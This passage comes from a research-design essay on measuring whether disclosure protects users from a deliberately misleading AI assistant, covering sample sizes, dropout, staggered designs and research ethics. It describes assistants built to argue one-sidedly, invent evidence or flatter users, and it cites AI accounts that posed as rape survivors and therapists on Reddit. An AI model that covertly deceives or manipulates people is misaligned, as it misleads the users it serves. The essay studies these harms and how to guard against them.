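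people per cell = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (difference to detect)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

One open conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.36 SD. Detecting that effect would take about 120 people in each of two groups, or 240 in total. If disclosure halves the effect, the difference to detect is 0.18 SD, and the formula gives 4 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0324, or about 970 people in each of four groups. The total is then 3,880, sixteen times as many. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of medical trials that cross two treatments, quotes similar advice to increase the sample "considerably" when the interaction is what matters.

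The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggests that a strong disclosure could realistically halve the effect, at least on the first day. A milder notice might do less. DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavier warning removed 28 per cent of the effect, and detecting a reduction of that size would take about 3,100 people per cell.

| Effect without disclosure | Share that disclosure removes | People per cell | With a good baseline measure | To recruit, if 40% then drop out |
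|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | Half | 970 | 490 | 820 |
| 0.36 SD | 28% | 3,100 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| 0.034 SD | Half | 109,000 | 55,000 | 92,000 |

The last row, for covert hints in ordinary use, is the strongest argument for scheduled conversations. It requires four cells of 109,000 people, or about 435,000 in total. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters and got 3,160 participants. At that rate, a study of that size would need nearly 700 million invitations.

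The fourth column shows how a baseline measure reduces the required sample. People who supported a policy in January mostly still support it in June, so their earlier answers explain much of the variation in their later ones. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of *r*, the required sample shrinks to 1 − *r*² of its original size. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.7, which cuts the sample to 51 per cent.

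Velez and colleagues probably did better than this. They had six earlier answers about basic income for each person, and their standard error was 0.018 SD, whereas a simple comparison of groups that size would give up to 0.040. That implies the baseline measures removed as much as four-fifths of the variance. Even with that reduction, the last row would need about 22,000 people per cell. Baseline answers also become less useful over the months, which is another reason to ask for a fresh rating just before each test conversation.

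The same approach works for choices. The e-book chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices from 26.8 to 61.2 per cent. This increase was so large that, if disclosure halved it, about 230 people per cell would be enough to detect the drop.

Dropout can exceed what researchers plan for. Maertens and colleagues allowed for 30 per cent in their climate experiment but lost 48 per cent in the groups they tested after a month, and finished with an average of 260 people per group instead of the 328 they wanted. The protection users get from learning how the system behaves may also fade. A study large enough to detect a halving of the AI's effect in the first week will probably miss a reduction of a quarter at 26 weeks. Detecting the smaller reduction would take about 3,900 people per cell, though baseline measures may lower that number.

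### When people quit

The people who drop out after reading that their assistant may be misleading them are probably the ones the notice affected most. Recruiting more people restores the sample size but doesn't correct the resulting bias.

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 25 and 17 people dropped out of the two groups assigned to learn about manipulation strategies, compared with 10 or 11 in each of the other groups. Most left while reading the briefing. Nearly all of them had also withdrawn on the recruitment website, which then hid their demographic details. The researchers therefore couldn't check how they differed from those who stayed. A long study should collect demographic details itself before participants read any briefing.

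The researchers should keep participants in the study even if they stop using the assistant, paying them for surveys and test conversations and analysing their results in their originally assigned groups. The test conversations would then show whether participants can resist the assistant's arguments, and the usage records would show whether they have avoided them.

If some participants drop out completely, researchers can give extra weight to participants who stayed and resemble them, for example in their last trust rating. This works only if the researchers measured whatever made people leave. Researchers can also assume that the missing people never changed their minds, as the main analysis in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* does by carrying their first answers forward. This is a poor assumption for people who may have left because they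 had changed their minds about the assistant.

Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee proposed in 2009, require less guesswork. For example, 72 per cent of people might stay in the cell with the misleading assistant and the disclosure, while 80 per cent stay in each of the other cells. If everyone who would stay in the first cell would also have stayed in the others, then one in ten of the people remaining in each of the other cells would have quit the first. The researchers can't tell which ones, so they recalculate the average for each of those other cells twice, once without the highest tenth of answers and once without the lowest. They use these averages to calculate the smallest and largest effects consistent with the dropout.

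These bounds quickly become too wide to be useful. If answers follow a bell curve, removing the top or bottom tenth shifts the average by about 0.2 SD, which is more than the 0.18 SD the study is meant to detect. Trimming three cells could shift the result by 0.6 SD in the worst case.

In one comparison in the conspiracy study, 90 per cent of people who talked to the AI stayed to the end, against 100 per cent of people who read a list of information. The AI seemed to reduce belief in a cover-up by 8.0 points more than the list, but the bounds on that difference ran from 4.0 to 13.2, and after allowing for chance the data were compatible with no effect. In another comparison, where 97 per cent of one group and nearly 100 per cent of the other stayed, the bounds were only 5.3 to 7.6. Keeping people in the study therefore helps much more than correcting for their absence later.

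The method assumes that a treatment doesn't make some people more willing to stay in the study and others less willing, as *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) explains. A disclosure might violate this assumption by driving some people away and making others curious enough to stay. The researchers could look for signs of this by asking people each week whether they expect to continue. If they also group people with similar opinions into blocks before randomising, as Velez and colleagues did, they could use the version of the bounds for that design in *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026).

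### Telling everyone eventually, or reminding people at random

In a staggered design, everyone receives the disclosure, but on different random dates, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) reports that early versions started treatment for an equal share of people in each period. Later work found it more efficient to start treatment for a few people in the early and late periods and more in the middle.

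Staggering the disclosure is ethically attractive because it shortens the deception for most people. But once the last group has read the notice, no uninformed group is left for comparison. If everyone had read it by week 12, the study couldn't measure its effect at week 26.

Some early staggered studies discarded the first results after each change because people were still adjusting. A study of whether AI persuasion or deception loses its effect would need to measure that adjustment. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) covers studies in which a treatment's effects carry over into later periods, and shows how to choose when each group starts treatment so that those effects can be estimated precisely.

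In *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015), Liao, Klasnja and colleagues proposed micro-randomised trials for health apps that send people prompts. The app randomly sends or withholds a prompt hundreds or thousands of times per person, and the researchers look at what the person does next. An assistant could similarly show a reminder that it may be one-sided in a random half of conversations.

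Randomizing the same users repeatedly would be a good way to test reminders but not the first disclosure, because someone who learns on Monday that her assistant may be misleading her still knows it on Tuesday. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) describes hybrid trials, which assign some features once at the start and others repeatedly. A study could assign the disclosure once and the reminders repeatedly. The same paper warns against sending more prompts than the finished product would, since people may get used to them.

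Planning such a hybrid is still difficult. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) gives a sample-size formula for comparing several kinds of prompt when the outcome is yes or no. It does not give one for measuring how an effect varies with circumstances, such as whether the user has already read the disclosure, and leaves that to future research.

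### Deceiving people for months

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of research with medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Doctors in those trials use the lowest dose that will work, monitor volunteers closely, let them leave at any time without penalty and try to protect people outside the trial. The equivalent of the lowest dose would be an assistant that deceives people about a few topics and answers honestly about everything else.

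Sen and colleagues cite the Zurich researchers' Reddit experiment as a warning. Its AI accounts posed as rape survivors and therapists and posted about 1,700 comments without the forum's knowledge or consent. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of those comments, suggests that individual consent may not be enough when an experiment can harm a community. A study of a private assistant is less likely to cause such harm, but users might still repeat the assistant's false claims to friends.

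The study should use topics where a mistake does little harm, which rules out medicine, savings, voting and personal crises. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) used fictional everyday scenarios. These are safe, but people check claims less carefully when nothing depends on them, so a study that uses them might overstate how gullible users are. Real questions with small stakes, such as which of two similar museums to visit, would be a reasonable compromise.

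The researchers would also need to watch the conversations. During a two-day pilot, Akbulut and colleagues noticed their chatbot making conversations more emotional, and they changed its instructions before the main study. In their side test on social media, Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to stop persuading anyone who showed distress, and their platform alerted them immediately to unsafe exchanges.

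American rules exempt some low-risk research from full ethical review. The exemption, as published by the Social Security Administration, covers interventions that are brief, harmless and unlikely to have lasting bad effects. If the research involves deception, participants must agree to it beforehand. SACHRP's *A Guidance and Educational Tool for Benign Behavioral Interventions* (2017), from a federal advisory committee, explains that only the intervention has to be brief, so a study with a long follow-up can still qualify. But months of using a misleading assistant is hardly a brief intervention. Ethics boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the eight-week basic-income experiment exempt, but its chatbot had instructions to argue a case, not to invent evidence. Researchers who plan to use deliberate falsehoods should expect a full review.

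Miller and colleagues recommend "authorised deception". In the consent form, researchers tell participants that they have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study, that an independent committee has confirmed that the form describes the main risks accurately, and that they will explain the deception at the end. Miller and colleagues argue that debriefing alone isn't enough, just as compensating someone for an injury doesn't mean she wasn't wronged.

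Such a form is itself a mild warning. Everybody reads it, so it doesn't favour any of the four cells, but even the people who don't get the disclosure know more than an ordinary user would. The study would therefore probably underestimate how much disclosure helps people who suspect nothing. Miller and colleagues cite two experiments in which advance notice of possible deception made no difference to the results. One of them had only 68 participants, and both used psychology students, who may expect psychologists to deceive them anyway.

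Under the American Psychological Association's guidelines, researchers should explain any deception to participants as early as is feasible, preferably when each person finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. They should also let participants withdraw their data. People who quit early need the explanation too, and Akbulut and colleagues debriefed those who had completed only part of their study.

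The debriefing should correct each false claim the participant heard, because learning about the deception may not be enough to undo its effects. Researchers could run a short survey a month later to check whether the false beliefs had come back, which would also provide missing evidence on how long corrections last.

### Results that would support each view

| View | Test conversations after disclosure | Ordinary use |
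|---|---|---|
| People learn and the influence fades | The effect on belief and choice shrinks and is still smaller at 26 weeks, including on new topics, while people go on accepting true claims | The assistant has less influence on informed users, even those who use it as much as before |
| Knowing is not enough | People detect the bias and trust the assistant less, but its effect on belief and choice barely changes | The assistant influences informed users nearly as much as others |
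| Exposure matters most | The effect is large, whether or not disclosure reduces it | The effect is small in every group, because people rarely meet the argument or stop using the assistant |

If people also resisted a different assistant, that would suggest they recognise tactics rather than merely remember who misled them. If the effect shrank at one week but returned by week 12, people would have learned something and then forgotten it, and regular reminders would be worth testing.

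The second view is the hardest to establish, because its supporters must show that any reduction is too small to matter. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this for the AI label by deciding beforehand that an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction would count as practically zero. To rule out a 25% reduction in a 0.36 SD effect, the long study would need about 3,000 people per cell, or about 1,600 with good baseline measures.

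The third view is partly compatible with the other two, since people could be easy to persuade in a test and still rarely encounter a persuasive argument outside it. The usage records would have to show that low exposure, rather than resistance, explains the weak effect in ordinary life.

Results for slanted arguments would be a poor guide to the effects of flattery, which users encounter far more often and may enjoy. The same study could include a flattering assistant, with and without disclosure, and measure how sure people become that they were right in a quarrel. If the two groups using an honest assistant also discussed quarrels, they could serve as the comparison, and the addition would require about 1,940 more people. Baseline measures might reduce that number.
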